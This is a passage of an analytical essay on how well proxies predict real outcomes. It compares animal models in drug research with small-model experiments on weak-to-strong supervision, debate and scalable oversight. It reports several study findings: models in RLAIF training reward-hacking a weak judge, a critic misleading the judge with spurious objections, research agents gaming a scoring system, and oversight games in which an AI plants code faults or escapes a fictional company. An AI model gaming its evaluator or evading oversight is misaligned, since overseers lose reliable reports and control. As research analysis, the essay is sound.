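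Perel, Roberts and colleagues (2007), in *Comparison of treatment effects between animal experiments and clinical trials*, first chose six treatments whose effects on patients were already clear, without knowing the animal results, and then collected the animal studies. The animal and human results agreed for three treatments: clot-dissolving drugs for stroke, bisphosphonates for osteoporosis, and steroids given before a premature birth to help the baby breathe. They disagreed for the other three: steroids for head injury, the stroke drug tirilazad, and antifibrinolytics, which reduce bleeding. *Retrospective harm benefit analysis of pre-clinical animal research for six treatment interventions* counts the premature-birth steroids as only a partial match, because the newborn animals breathed better but did not clearly survive more often. Perel and colleagues warned against drawing a general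 rate from six treatments, but their cases are detailed enough to show what went wrong.

In the head-injury experiments, researchers hung injured mice from a taut string and counted those that held on for less than five seconds as severely disabled. Steroids cut the odds of severe disability by 42 percent. *Recent advances in traumatic brain injury* summarises a trial with 10,008 patients, in which 21.1 percent of those who received steroids died within two weeks, compared with 17.9 percent of those on placebo. Perel and colleagues judged the mouse studies sound as experiments, though all came from one laboratory. But the mice received the drug within five minutes of injury, while patients received it up to eight hours after. Many patients also had other injuries or low blood pressure, which none of the animal experiments reproduced.

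The largest survey is *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (2024), by Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues. They drew 367 treatments for 54 diseases from 122 systematic reviews. Of the 281 treatments whose first animal study was more than ten years old, half had entered some kind of human study, 40 percent had entered a randomised trial, and 5 percent had been approved. Approval rates differed widely between fields: none of the 16 treatments for mental disorders had been approved, compared with 1 percent for diseases of the circulatory system and 20 percent for cancer, though the cancer figure is based on only 15 treatments.

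The denominator of this figure included every eligible treatment in the reviews, whether or not it had worked in animals. *The 5% Problem*, an article on how other researchers received the result, incorrectly describes the figure as the approval rate among treatments that had worked in animals. Ineichen and colleagues caution that reviews about translation may be more common in fields that already have a success to report.

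*From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues, 2026) covered only sudden injuries such as burns and spinal damage, but it followed each treatment further. One in five of its 1,257 small-animal studies, nearly all in rodents, led to a human trial. Of 83 drugs with enough clinical information to classify, only three (3.6 percent) became the first of their kind to win approval for the use tested in animals. But the 83 also include 29 drugs that regulators approved for something else, 27 that are still experimental or have no route to approval, and nine borderline cases. Excluding these leaves three successes and 15 definite failures.

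Four treatments accounted for an unusually large share of the animal studies in this survey that led to trials: the antibiotic minocycline, cooling the body, erythropoietin and progesterone. All four later failed or gave inconclusive results in people. Entwistle and colleagues suggest that the many positive animal publications may have been a warning sign. Four cases are too few to establish this, but they show that researchers' enthusiasm was a poor guide to results in people.

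### Why agreement can be high when approvals are rare

Ineichen and colleagues also reported "86% concordance" between positive results in animals and in people. This figure is a ratio of proportions, not the percentage of treatments on which animal and human results agreed. For 62 treatments with at least five animal studies each, 79 percent of the animal studies were positive, compared with 62 percent of the clinical studies and 50 percent of the randomised trials. The researchers compared the animal and clinical shares for each treatment and pooled the ratios, which gave 0.86.

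A ratio like this can look excellent even when animal results predict human results badly. Suppose 80 percent of animal studies and 40 percent of clinical studies favour one drug, while 40 percent of animal studies and 80 percent of clinical studies favour another. The ratios are 0.5 and 2. Their average on a logarithmic scale, which is usual for ratios, is exactly 1, although the animal studies ranked the two drugs in the wrong order.

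When useful drugs are rare, an animal test can match human results in most cases and still pass mostly useless drugs. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate drugs would help patients, and the test is right about 80 percent of the useful drugs and 80 percent of the useless ones. It passes 40 useful drugs and 190 useless ones, so only 17 percent of the drugs it passes would work. Oversight researchers who screen many speculative methods with small models face the same problem.

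Approval is also a much harder test than a positive early study. Ineichen and colleagues counted a study as positive if it had a good result on any outcome, and they relied on how the original researchers described that result. Early trials are often small and have no control group. Ineichen and colleagues think animal studies and early trials may agree partly because they share these weaknesses, and that the treatments then fail in strict trials. But half of the treatments never entered a human study. Some may have lacked money or a sponsor, so counting them as failed predictions could understate how well animal studies predict human results.

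Whether an animal result counts as having predicted the human one also depends on how researchers define success. Huang, Pawel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the applicability of replication success metrics in animal-to-human translation*, started from a review of amino acid supplements in pregnancy, which lowered blood pressure by about 24 mmHg in animals and 4 mmHg in people. Under the usual rule, both effects must be statistically significant and in the same direction, so this result could pass, but it would fail a rule that required effects of similar size. Huang and colleagues then compared nine rules in 648 simulated scenarios and found that none was best in all of them. Simply pooling the animal and human data often indicated success when only one species had strong evidence.

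### Stroke drugs and the missing results

NXY-059 was a drug meant to protect brain cells after a stroke. It worked well in animals, and the first large trial, reported in 2006 with about 1,700 patients, found a small reduction in disability. A second trial with about 3,300 found no benefit. Malcolm Macleod and colleagues then reviewed the animal experiments and found that the drug had appeared much less effective in those that took basic precautions, such as assigning animals at random and keeping the person who measured the damage from knowing which animals had received the drug.

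These precautions matter because a researcher who knows which rats are in which group may unintentionally give the drug to the sturdier ones or trace the area of dead tissue as slightly smaller in treated rats. *Prof Benchie and Dr Athena* describes a survey of 290 emergency medicine conference abstracts, all on animals or cell lines. Studies with neither randomisation nor blinding had about five times the odds of reporting a significant result, compared with studies that had both. Only 18 percent of the rodent studies that Entwistle and colleagues examined described an adequate method of randomisation.

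Many unfavourable results also never appeared in print. *Can Animal Models of Disease Reliably Inform Human Studies?* (van der Worp, Howells and colleagues, 2010) discusses an analysis, led by Emily Sena, of 525 publications on stroke treatments in animals. Only ten reported no significant effect on the amount of brain damage. Results from small experiments should scatter widely on both sides of the true effect, so when the published ones lean heavily towards benefit, some of the others are probably missing. Sena and colleagues used this reasoning to estimate that 214 experiments were unpublished, in addition to the 1,359 they found. Allowing for the missing experiments reduced the average benefit from 31.3 to 23.8 percent, so the published literature overstated it by about 30 percent. The estimate is indirect, since small experiments can show larger effects for other reasons.

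The benefit in animals is still substantial after correcting for selective publication, so selective publication cannot be the whole explanation. Perel and colleagues found that tirilazad reduced the volume of damaged brain by 29 percent in animals, but patients who received it did worse. The animals were typically treated after ten minutes and the patients after five hours. By contrast, clot-dissolving drugs worked in both animals and patients, although the animal studies of them also showed strong signs of publication bias. Researchers had tested these drugs in older animals, in animals with other illnesses, and after a range of delays.

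Better experiments may not be enough. *Is animal research sufficiently evidence based to be a cornerstone*, a BMJ article critical of animal research, cites a review which found no sign that stroke treatments translated to humans more often after a decade of efforts to raise the quality of animal studies. Some human trials also went ahead without good animal evidence, so their failure doesn't show whether good animal evidence predicts human results. After trials of the stroke drug nimodipine disappointed, researchers reviewed the animal studies and concluded that these had never shown a convincing benefit. *Can prospective systematic reviews of animal studies improve clinical translation?* lists several similar cases, including a tuberculosis vaccine.

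### The ALS mouse

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) destroys the nerve cells that control movement. For years, the standard animal model was a mouse carrying a mutated human gene that causes some inherited cases. By 2008, at least 50 publications had described treatments that lengthened this mouse's life, but only one drug, riluzole, had helped patients, and its benefit was small.

Sean Scott and colleagues at the ALS Therapy Development Institute suspected that many of these treatments had never worked in the mouse either. Using records from 5,429 mice, they found that survival also depended on sex, litter and the number of copies of the gene, since a mouse can lose copies. When they retested eight drugs from earlier studies in larger, better balanced groups of mice, none extended survival. The institute later tested more than 100 drugs, many of which had earlier appeared to slow the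 disease in the same kind of mouse, and found none that helped.

Experiments with few animals can easily make a useless drug appear to work. Suppose the survival time of untreated mice has a standard deviation of 10 days. With ten mice in each group, the difference between the groups' average survival has a standard error of about 4.5 days, so a useless drug will appear to add at least 4.5 days about one time in six. With 40 mice per group, this would happen about one time in 45. If many laboratories run small experiments and publish only the encouraging ones, many of the published benefits can be false.

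Litters make the problem worse because littermates share genes and early conditions. If most of the treated mice come from two long-lived litters, their survival reflects their families as well as the drug. Ten such mice provide much less information than ten unrelated ones would. Scott and colleagues recommended dividing each litter between the treated and untreated groups.

Weak-to-strong experiments could have the same fault. Ten students trained on labels from one weak supervisor are like littermates, because they all learn from the same mistakes. Their scores may agree closely and still be a poor guide to the results with a different supervisor of the same accuracy.

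For most of the drugs in the failed ALS trials, researchers had not reliably established the effect in mice, so the failures don't prove that the mouse was unlike the patients. Testing the mouse as a predictor requires comparing a drug's real effect in mice with its effect in people. The rigorous retests did raise a different doubt about the mouse, because riluzole was one of the eight drugs that showed no benefit.

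### One dataset, opposite verdicts

In 2013 Junhee Seok and colleagues compared how genes responded to serious inflammation in people and in mice. The people were patients with burns or other severe injuries and healthy volunteers given a bacterial toxin. The researchers selected genes whose activity changed significantly in people and looked at the matching genes in mice. Changes in the mouse genes explained at most about 10 percent of the variation in the human ones, close to what chance would give. Johnson (2021), in *Lost in Translation*, writes that these results helped explain why 150 trials of drugs for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had failed after the drugs worked in mice.

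Keizo Takao and Tsuyoshi Miyakawa analysed the same data in 2015 and concluded that mice mimic human inflammation very well. They restricted the comparison to genes whose activity changed significantly in both species. Between 77 and 93 percent of these genes changed in the same direction, depending on the conditions compared, and the correlations ranged from 0.43 to 0.68. The original group objected that selecting genes by how they responded in mice had built some of the agreement into the result.

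A made-up example shows how both analyses can be arithmetically correct. Suppose 1,000 genes change in patients. In mice, 300 of them also change clearly, 240 in the same direction as in patients. The other 700 barely respond in mice, and half of them match the patients' direction by chance. Agreement is 80 percent among the 300 genes and 59 percent among all 1,000. Selecting the genes that change clearly in mice explains much of the difference, but not the 80 percent, since unrelated responses would match in direction only about half the time.

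Seok and colleagues measured how much of the human response the mouse reproduces, while Takao and Miyakawa tested whether the two species agree among genes that change in both. Predicting the human response from mouse data alone requires a third figure, the proportion of all genes changing in mice that change the same way in people. None of these figures establishes whether a drug that works in mice will work in patients, because that depends on whether the shared responses involve the genes that matter for the disease.

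Researchers comparing a small model's mistakes with people's will have to make the same choice between counting every question that people get wrong and counting only those the model also gets wrong. The second option could make the model look much more human, so ideally they would decide before seeing the results.

### Treatments that fail in animals but would help people

A proxy can also lead researchers to discard something useful. Evidence on these false negatives is thin, because researchers rarely give patients a drug that has failed in animals. In the survey by Ineichen and colleagues, only 27 of 1,496 animal studies (under 2 percent) were negative, and another 19 percent found no clear effect. There are too few negative results here to show much about how often a negative animal result is wrong.

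Perel and colleagues began with the human results, so they could look for false negatives. Antifibrinolytics clearly reduce bleeding during surgery, but only one of the eight animal reports gave enough data on blood loss to calculate the size and uncertainty of the effect. This is more a lack of evidence than a wrong prediction. The steroids for premature birth are more worrying. They save newborn babies' lives, but in sheep the odds of death were 12.5 times higher with the treatment. That estimate is very uncertain (95 percent confidence interval 1.9 to 79.2), but a researcher who had only the sheep results might well have abandoned the treatment.

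Riluzole may be another example. It helps ALS patients slightly but showed no benefit in the careful retest in ALS mice. An effect that small would be easy to miss in either species.

Psychiatry gives a more systematic reason to expect false negatives. In the forced swim test, researchers put a rodent in water and measure how soon it stops struggling. *Encore* (Petković and Chaudhury, 2022) reports that the test responds well to the classic antidepressants but rarely detects new kinds. *Evaluation of animal models of neurobehavioral disorders* warns more generally that models chosen mainly for predicting the effects of existing drugs may be unsuited to finding treatments that work on a new principle. Similarly, researchers who choose small-model supervisors for reproducing the success of familiar training methods may reject an unfamiliar method that would have helped people.

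For 49 of the treatments in the survey by Ineichen and colleagues, the first animal study appeared after the first human one. Treatments that reached patients without first passing an animal test are an underused source of evidence. They could show how often animal tests would have ruled out something useful, provided that the later animal researchers did not already know the human results. Oversight researchers could gather similar evidence by trying a few methods with people even after the methods fail with small models.

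### A better proxy or more candidates

Between 1950 and 2010, the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold, even though laboratories became far faster at making and testing compounds. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, proposed that small losses in predictive validity could have cancelled these gains. In their model, each candidate drug has a score on the laboratory test and a score on the outcome that matters, and predictive validity is the correlation between the two. A drug advances only if its laboratory score passes a threshold.

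A simpler version shows why the correlation matters so much. Let P be a candidate's score with the proxy and T its score with the target, both standard normal, so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If their correlation is r, then

T = rP + √(1 − r²) × e,

where e is an independent random quantity with a mean of 0. On average, a candidate with proxy score P therefore has a true score of rP. If a researcher tries n candidates and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, its expected true score is r times the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. That maximum is about 1.54 for ten draws and 3.24 for a thousand.

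| Candidates tried | r = 0.2 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 1.62 |

The scores are in standard deviations above the average candidate. Choosing the best of ten candidates with a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.77, which is higher than choosing the best of a thousand with a correlation of 0.2. At 0.2, a researcher would need about 10,000 candidates to do as well. The expected score rises in proportion to the correlation, but very slowly with the number of candidates.

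Scannell and Bosley found a similar pattern in the share of passing drugs that would succeed. When successes were rare, raising the correlation by 0.1 often helped more than testing ten times as many compounds. Adding more tests of the same quality was inefficient. In an example where one in ten candidates was good, finding each good one took 14 candidates with a single test at a correlation of 0.9, 33 with two tests in a row at 0.7, and 70 with three at 0.6.

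Adding another test can make decisions worse if its results agree closely with those of an earlier test but poorly with the target. Testing several small language models could have this problem if they were all trained on similar text. Athéa and Heck recommend comparing several organisms to judge how far a biological result generalises, which works best when the organisms are different enough that their results could differ.

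Scannell and Bosley distinguish validity, which is whether a test measures the right thing, from reliability, which is whether it gives the same answer when repeated. Larger samples can improve reliability but not validity. Poor reliability lowers the correlation a researcher can use. If a proxy's underlying scores correlate with the target at 0.5, but half the variation in measured scores is noise, the usable correlation falls to about 0.35 and the figure for the best of ten candidates to 0.54. The ALS studies had poor reliability, regardless of how valid the mouse model was.

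The simple model assumes that candidates are independent and that the correlation is the same among the best scorers as among the rest. A thousand slight variants of one oversight method amount to far fewer than a thousand independent candidates. The highest scorers may be the ones that exploit some quirk of the proxy, in which case the table is too optimistic about large searches. Scannell and Bosley's explanation for rising drug costs is also still a hypothesis. They suggest that good models lead to cures and then fall out of use, leaving researchers with the diseases for which the models are poor.

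Nobody knows the correlation (r) between oversight results from small models and those from humans, and a modest study would not measure it precisely. If researchers tested ten methods with both small models and humans and found a correlation of 0.5, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −0.2 to 0.86. Scannell and Bosley acknowledge that estimates of predictive validity in medicine are also usually educated guesses.

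### Checks for a proxy experiment

The medical failures suggest several things to check before relying on a result from proxy overseers:

- Whether the result holds across independently trained supervisors and different tasks, and not just across repeated runs with one supervisor.
- Whether the competing methods had the same data, computing budget and amount of tuning.
- Whether anyone could see the true answers while choosing the method or deciding which outputs to exclude.
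- How many methods, tasks and settings the researchers tried, including those they left out of the publication.
- How far the proxy's conditions differ from those of human overseers, such as the time available and the stage at which they can intervene.
- Whether the researchers fixed their measure of success, and the cases it covers, before seeing the results.
- How well earlier results with this proxy matched results with people, and whether those earlier methods worked in the same way as the new one.
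- If a later experiment with people disagrees, whether it was large and careful enough to count against the proxy.

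## Experiments in which models supervise models

Researchers often use the true answers for more than computing the final score, for instance to choose between methods, adjust settings or decide when to stop training. People overseeing superhuman AI will not have these answers, so a result that depended on such uses is weaker evidence about human oversight.

### Language, chess and chatbot preferences

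Burns and colleagues paired weaker and stronger models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task. The largest model took about ten million times as much compute to pretrain as the smallest.

The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. Each dataset was converted into yes-or-no judgements, with the two classes balanced so that guessing would score 50 percent. The supervisor trained on half of each dataset and labelled the other half with probabilities, such as a 70 percent chance that an answer was right. In the chess task, the models predicted the best first move in a puzzle. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles and labelled another 50,000 with its own predictions. For reward modelling, the models predicted which of two chatbot responses a person had preferred.

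The simplest approach, which Burns and colleagues call naive, is to train the student on the weak labels and do nothing else. It worked much better on some tasks than on others.

| Task | PGR with naive training | With a larger student and the same supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 0.4 when the gap is small | PGR falls |
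| Reward modelling | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Little improvement |

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every pairing. When people oversee ever more capable systems, the student will improve while the supervisor stays the same. The language trend suggests that students will then recover more of the performance gap, but the chess trend suggests that they will recover less. Of the three tasks, reward modelling is the closest to how developers train assistants, and students recovered the smallest share of the gap on it. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They left open why students recovered so much less of the gap on reward modelling than on the language tasks.

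PGR can also be positive when weak supervision has made the student worse. The models had seen many chess games in pretraining, and some students with very weak supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same model did without any puzzle training. Suppose a supervisor solves 20 percent of the puzzles, the student 40 percent and the strong ceiling 70 percent. PGR is 0.4, but if the model could already solve 45 percent before puzzle training, the weak labels made it worse.

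Training for too long on weak labels also hurt the student. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell, even before it had seen every training example once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment raised PGR by about 0.15 compared with training to the end, but finding that moment required the true answers. Stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels, which any overseer could do, achieved only about a third of that gain. Burns and colleagues used the weak-label rule for their language results and described using the true answers to decide when to stop as cheating.

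### Letting the student disagree

Burns and colleagues wanted the student to learn what its supervisor intended without copying the mistakes. They therefore added a term to the training objective that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions:

L = (1 − α) × CE(f, w) + α × CE(f, h)

Training adjusts the student to make L small. For each question, f is the student's probability that the answer is correct, and w is the supervisor's. The student's verdict, h, is 1 if f is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. CE is cross-entropy, a measure of error that is smallest when the student's probability equals its target. The weight α sets how much h counts in L.

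The two terms combine into a single target for the student, (1 − α)w + αh. Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 30 percent chance of being correct and the student gives it 80 percent, which is above the threshold, so h = 1. Naive training would pull the student down towards 0.3. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student's estimate stays close to 0.8. Burns and colleagues started α at 0 and raised it over the first fifth of training to 0.5, or to 0.75 for the largest students. The weak labels therefore dominate early in training, when the student presumably still has to learn the task.

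With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It did slightly worse than naive training for smaller students and lowered accuracy in some settings, such as when supervisor and student were close in size. It also depends on the student being right more often than not when it disagrees with the supervisor, because it would reinforce the student's confident errors too.

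The result has better safeguards than most in this field, since the gain was largest with GPT-4, which Burns and colleagues had held back from the tuning. But their method used information that real overseers may lack. They set the threshold so that exactly half of the answers in each batch counted as correct, which suited datasets they had balanced themselves. This usually made little difference, but it helped considerably in a few settings. On unbalanced tasks, they would have to estimate the proportion of correct answers from the weak labels. If people can't tell which of a superhuman system's programs contain a hidden flaw, their labels may also give a poor estimate of how many do.

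In chess, naive training worked best when the gap between supervisor and student was small, so Burns and colleagues tried crossing a large gap in several steps. In this method, called bootstrapping, a small model labels puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which then labels puzzles for the next. They used two intermediate models before the final student. Accuracy kept rising with the size of the final student, whereas with naive training it had levelled off. Each step used 50,000 new puzzles, so the whole chain used three times as many as a naive run, although the final student trained on the usual number. Some of the gain might come from the additional puzzles.

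The confidence loss helped most on language tasks, bootstrapping on chess, and further pretraining on the conversations themselves for reward models. Burns and colleagues reported that no method worked everywhere and that most of the roughly ten other ideas they listed gave no consistent benefit in early trials. They could match methods to tasks because they had the true answers. Someone supervising a superhuman model would have to choose a method without knowing whether the task was more like the language datasets or more like chess.

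### When the questions change

In these main experiments, the training and test questions came from the same source. People overseeing superhuman AI will probably label the work they can check and rely on the system for work they can't, so the system's training examples will differ from the cases that matter most.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Myeongho Jeon and colleagues found that naive training fails under distribution shifts and often leaves the student worse than its weak supervisors. Their method, which uses several supervisors, beat the alternatives by more than 30 percent on shifted tasks and gave more weight to the more accurate supervisors. To use it with people, developers would need overseers who differ in reliability in ways that training can detect.

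*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) examines how much of the trouble comes from the weak labels. It compares three reward models on a new domain, meaning a type of preference data that the student did not train on. The first learned from true labels in the new domain, the second from true labels in the original domain, and the third from weak labels in the original domain. The total shortfall of the third model then splits into two parts:

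total shortfall = (first − second) + (second − third)

Changing domain lowered accuracy by an average of 5.22 points. Weak labels lowered it by a further 1.15 points on average with naive training, 1.05 with a confidence-based method and 0.23 with ANCHOR, which did best. With naive training, about four fifths of the shortfall would therefore have occurred even if every label had been correct. This could still be consistent with Jeon and colleagues' result, because a student may do worse than its supervisor on new questions even when better labels would hardly have helped.

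Burns and colleagues saw a similar limit on chess. Models trained on true answers to easy puzzles did about as well as they had without that training, or slightly worse, on puzzles rated 2000 or higher, which are hard for most human players. On the language tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well on examples of all difficulties. If human oversight resembles the chess case, careful labels on easy work will not be enough to train models to do hard work.

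### Weak models as judges

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues ran the broadest early test of debate, with models that are now well out of date. They used 128 questions from each of nine datasets. Gemini Pro 1.5 served as the debaters and consultants, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5.

Judges were more accurate after a debate than after consultancy, but debate had an easy advantage in this comparison because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. A harder test is whether judges do better with a debate than when they answer alone. When only the debaters could read the source text, every judge except Gemma 7B did better with a debate. When the judge could see everything and the task had no images, debate made GPT-3.5 more accurate (p = 0.037), made no clear difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and made Gemma 7B less accurate. One result at that level of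 significance, among several comparisons, is weak evidence that debate helps.

The results were more encouraging when a model chose which answer to defend. A lone consultant persuaded the judge about equally often whether its answer was right or wrong. Judges rejected many more wrong answers when an opponent was present, though they also rejected more right ones. Training a model on these verdicts would be less likely to reinforce its mistakes with debate than with consultancy.

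In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave newer models hard programming and logic problems, with all the material visible to the judge. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the weaker judge decided whether it was correct. They scored judges on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. Compared with a consultant arguing alone, the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debater and judge, and made no clear difference in the other two.

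In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions. The judges also checked less themselves when a critic was present. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. It tended to summarise the criticism instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis because it rests on five pairings. The size of the effect also depended on how the judge's prompt was worded, and a simpler prompt cut the gain in one pairing from 14.0 points to 7.3.

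A researcher using only gpt-oss-20B as a stand-in for people would have concluded that a critic doesn't help, while one using only Claude Opus 4.5 would have expected a gain of nearly 16 points. Before choosing either model, a researcher would want to know how often human judges check a critic's claims.

### Debate as a source of reward

None of these judging experiments trained a model by debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) supplied some of the missing evidence. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's verdicts replace people's. Reward hacking here means the model in training learns to exploit the judge's errors.

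Researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the judge read each solution and its approval was the reward. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, who argued against the solution before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the true answers only for measurement, not in either kind of training.

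The baseline model soon learned to win approval for wrong solutions, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was only about two points higher with the critic, at 74.7 percent compared with 72.6 percent for the baseline. A model trained directly on true answers reached 77.3 percent.

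Kenton and colleagues describe this as recovering 45 percent of the performance gap, but they measured the gap from the baseline model rather than the weak supervisor. The judge solved 66.7 percent of the test problems on its own. Measured from that score, as in Burns and colleagues' definition, PGR would be about 0.76 with debate and 0.56 without. The 45 percent is therefore not comparable with the figures for language tasks or chess.

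Finding the peak requires knowing the true answers, so the stability afterwards matters more for human oversight than the extra two points. Part of that stability could come from slower learning, because the debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower learning may delay exploitation even without a critic, although it would not obviously explain the higher peak.

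The debate also needed a rule suited to its judge. In early runs the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting the critic to 150 words fixed this but prevented it from fully explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues think that models trained by debate will probably exploit the judge by default unless they are restricted in some such way. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver's accuracy rose but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. People may have less patience with long criticisms and more trouble with other kinds, so developers would have to find the right restrictions for human judges separately.

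The training experiment also qualifies an earlier finding by Elasky and colleagues, that rebuttals after the first criticism made no difference to verdicts. When Kenton and colleagues trained with an even weaker judge, the model exploited the judge faster, but adding a rebuttal by the solver compensated for this. A researcher who had tested rebuttals only on untrained models might have dropped a feature that helps during training.

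### As the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight fails as the system being overseen becomes stronger. They had models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat oversight. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy. In the code game, the overseer inspects a program in which the opponent may have planted a hidden fault. In the wargame, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company. In debate, the judge is the overseer.

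They gave each model separate ratings as overseer and as opponent, using the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating is E_G and the opponent's is E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins 50 percent of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9 percent of the time. Engels and colleagues then plotted these ratings against each model's general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between responses.

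In debate, models with greater general ability were better judges but not more successful debaters on the main dataset, and neither role improved much on another. In the code game, general ability helped the attackers more than the inspectors, mostly because stronger attackers more often produced a fault that worked. Their working faults were no harder to spot than those of weaker attackers.

Engels and colleagues also modelled nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. This resembles bootstrapping, but a single failure breaks the chain, so they multiplied the chances of success at each step and looked for the number of steps that gave the highest overall chance. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated success rates of 51.7 percent in debate, 13.5 percent in Mafia, 10.0 percent in the code game and 9.4 percent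 in the wargame. The rates fell further for stronger systems.

The debate figure looks much better than the others, but the games have different baselines. Engels and colleagues based their debates on a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues in which judges chose between two answers, so a judge who guessed would be right half the time. The calculation also treats the steps as independent and assumes that a model that passes one check is a trustworthy overseer at the next. The opponents were playing a role assigned by a prompt. The figures are therefore more useful for showing that the type of oversight task matters than for estimating the odds of successfully overseeing a real superhuman system.

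### Nine agents and two researchers

In 2026, Wen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, revisited the original weak-to-strong experiment to test whether AI agents could invent better training methods. The supervisor and student were Qwen models with half a billion and four billion parameters, both very small by current standards. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

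Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data. When Wen and colleagues left out these suggestions, the agents soon converged on a few ideas and made less progress, though they still reached nearly three times the human score.

The comparison favours the agents, which were free to invent new methods and had far more hours to work, while the researchers spent a week adjusting existing methods. The agents could not see the true answers, but they could submit predictions and receive a PGR score as often as they liked, and each score carried some information about the answers. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set essentially a validation set, the kind researchers use to tune a method before its final test. An agent could also train the same method from many random starting points (seeds) and keep whichever scored best,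 which raises the score even if the method is no better. Agents gamed the scoring in other ways too, and Anthropic disqualified the entries in which it detected this. Preventing such behaviour would have required limiting submissions to around ten in hundreds of hours.

The 0.97 came after so much feedback that it needs to be confirmed on new tasks. Anthropic reports that the best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematics solutions and 0.47 on judging code, which was still about twice the human baseline. A second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's judgements before training, which were poor on code. The researchers kept both methods unchanged but allowed new settings for each task, so even these scores do not come from a single trial with everything fixed in advance.

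On mathematics and code, some of the agents' ideas exploited patterns in the datasets without using the weak labels or the student's knowledge. These shortcuts scored well even on test questions from a different source or difficulty level. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend developing methods on several kinds of task and then testing them on entirely new datasets.

### The production test

Anthropic next tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using its own training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The gain on a held-out test was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The method had scored 0.78 on the small models, according to the technical report by Wen and colleagues, so the trial doesn't show whether the method that scored 0.97 would have worked. Anthropic nevertheless called the tested method the agents' most effective in its summary, and The Decoder's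 *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* likewise reported that the winning method had failed.

The method treats the weak labels as noisy evidence. Before training, the strong model is prompted in several ways to choose the better of two responses. The supervisor's error rate is then estimated for different kinds of example. Bayes' rule combines the strong model's answers and these error rates with each weak label to produce a corrected label, and the strong model, now the student, trains on the corrected labels. In two further rounds of correction, the student's predictions replace the strong model's original answers.

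This works only if the strong model already has clear preferences. Suppose the supervisor prefers response A and is right 70 percent of the time on such examples. If the strong model gives B a 90 percent chance of being better, the combined probability for A falls to about 21 percent and the label switches to B. If the strong model gives B only a 52 percent chance, the combined probability for A is about 68 percent and the label hardly changes.

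Sonnet 4's preferences on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited these preferences badly, since they asked the model to choose between A and B without letting it reason first.

Alternatively, the method may have exploited features of its test bed, the small Qwen models and the public chat data, that were absent in production. Wen and colleagues accept that the agents' ideas tend to exploit such features. The two explanations overlap, since clear preferences before training are one such feature. A further trial could help separate them. If Sonnet 4 showed clear and accurate preferences after reasoning, and the student then improved, poor elicitation would explain the first result. If the student still did not improve despite those preferences, the method would be in more doubt.

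The failure on code somewhat supports the second reading, because that method also relied on the strong model's initial judgments and failed where those were poor. Under either reading, the small-model score did not predict the result on Sonnet 4. This is a single null result with one method, so it can't establish how often weak-to-strong gains disappear at larger scale. But moving from small models to a large one is a much smaller change than moving to people overseeing superhuman AI.

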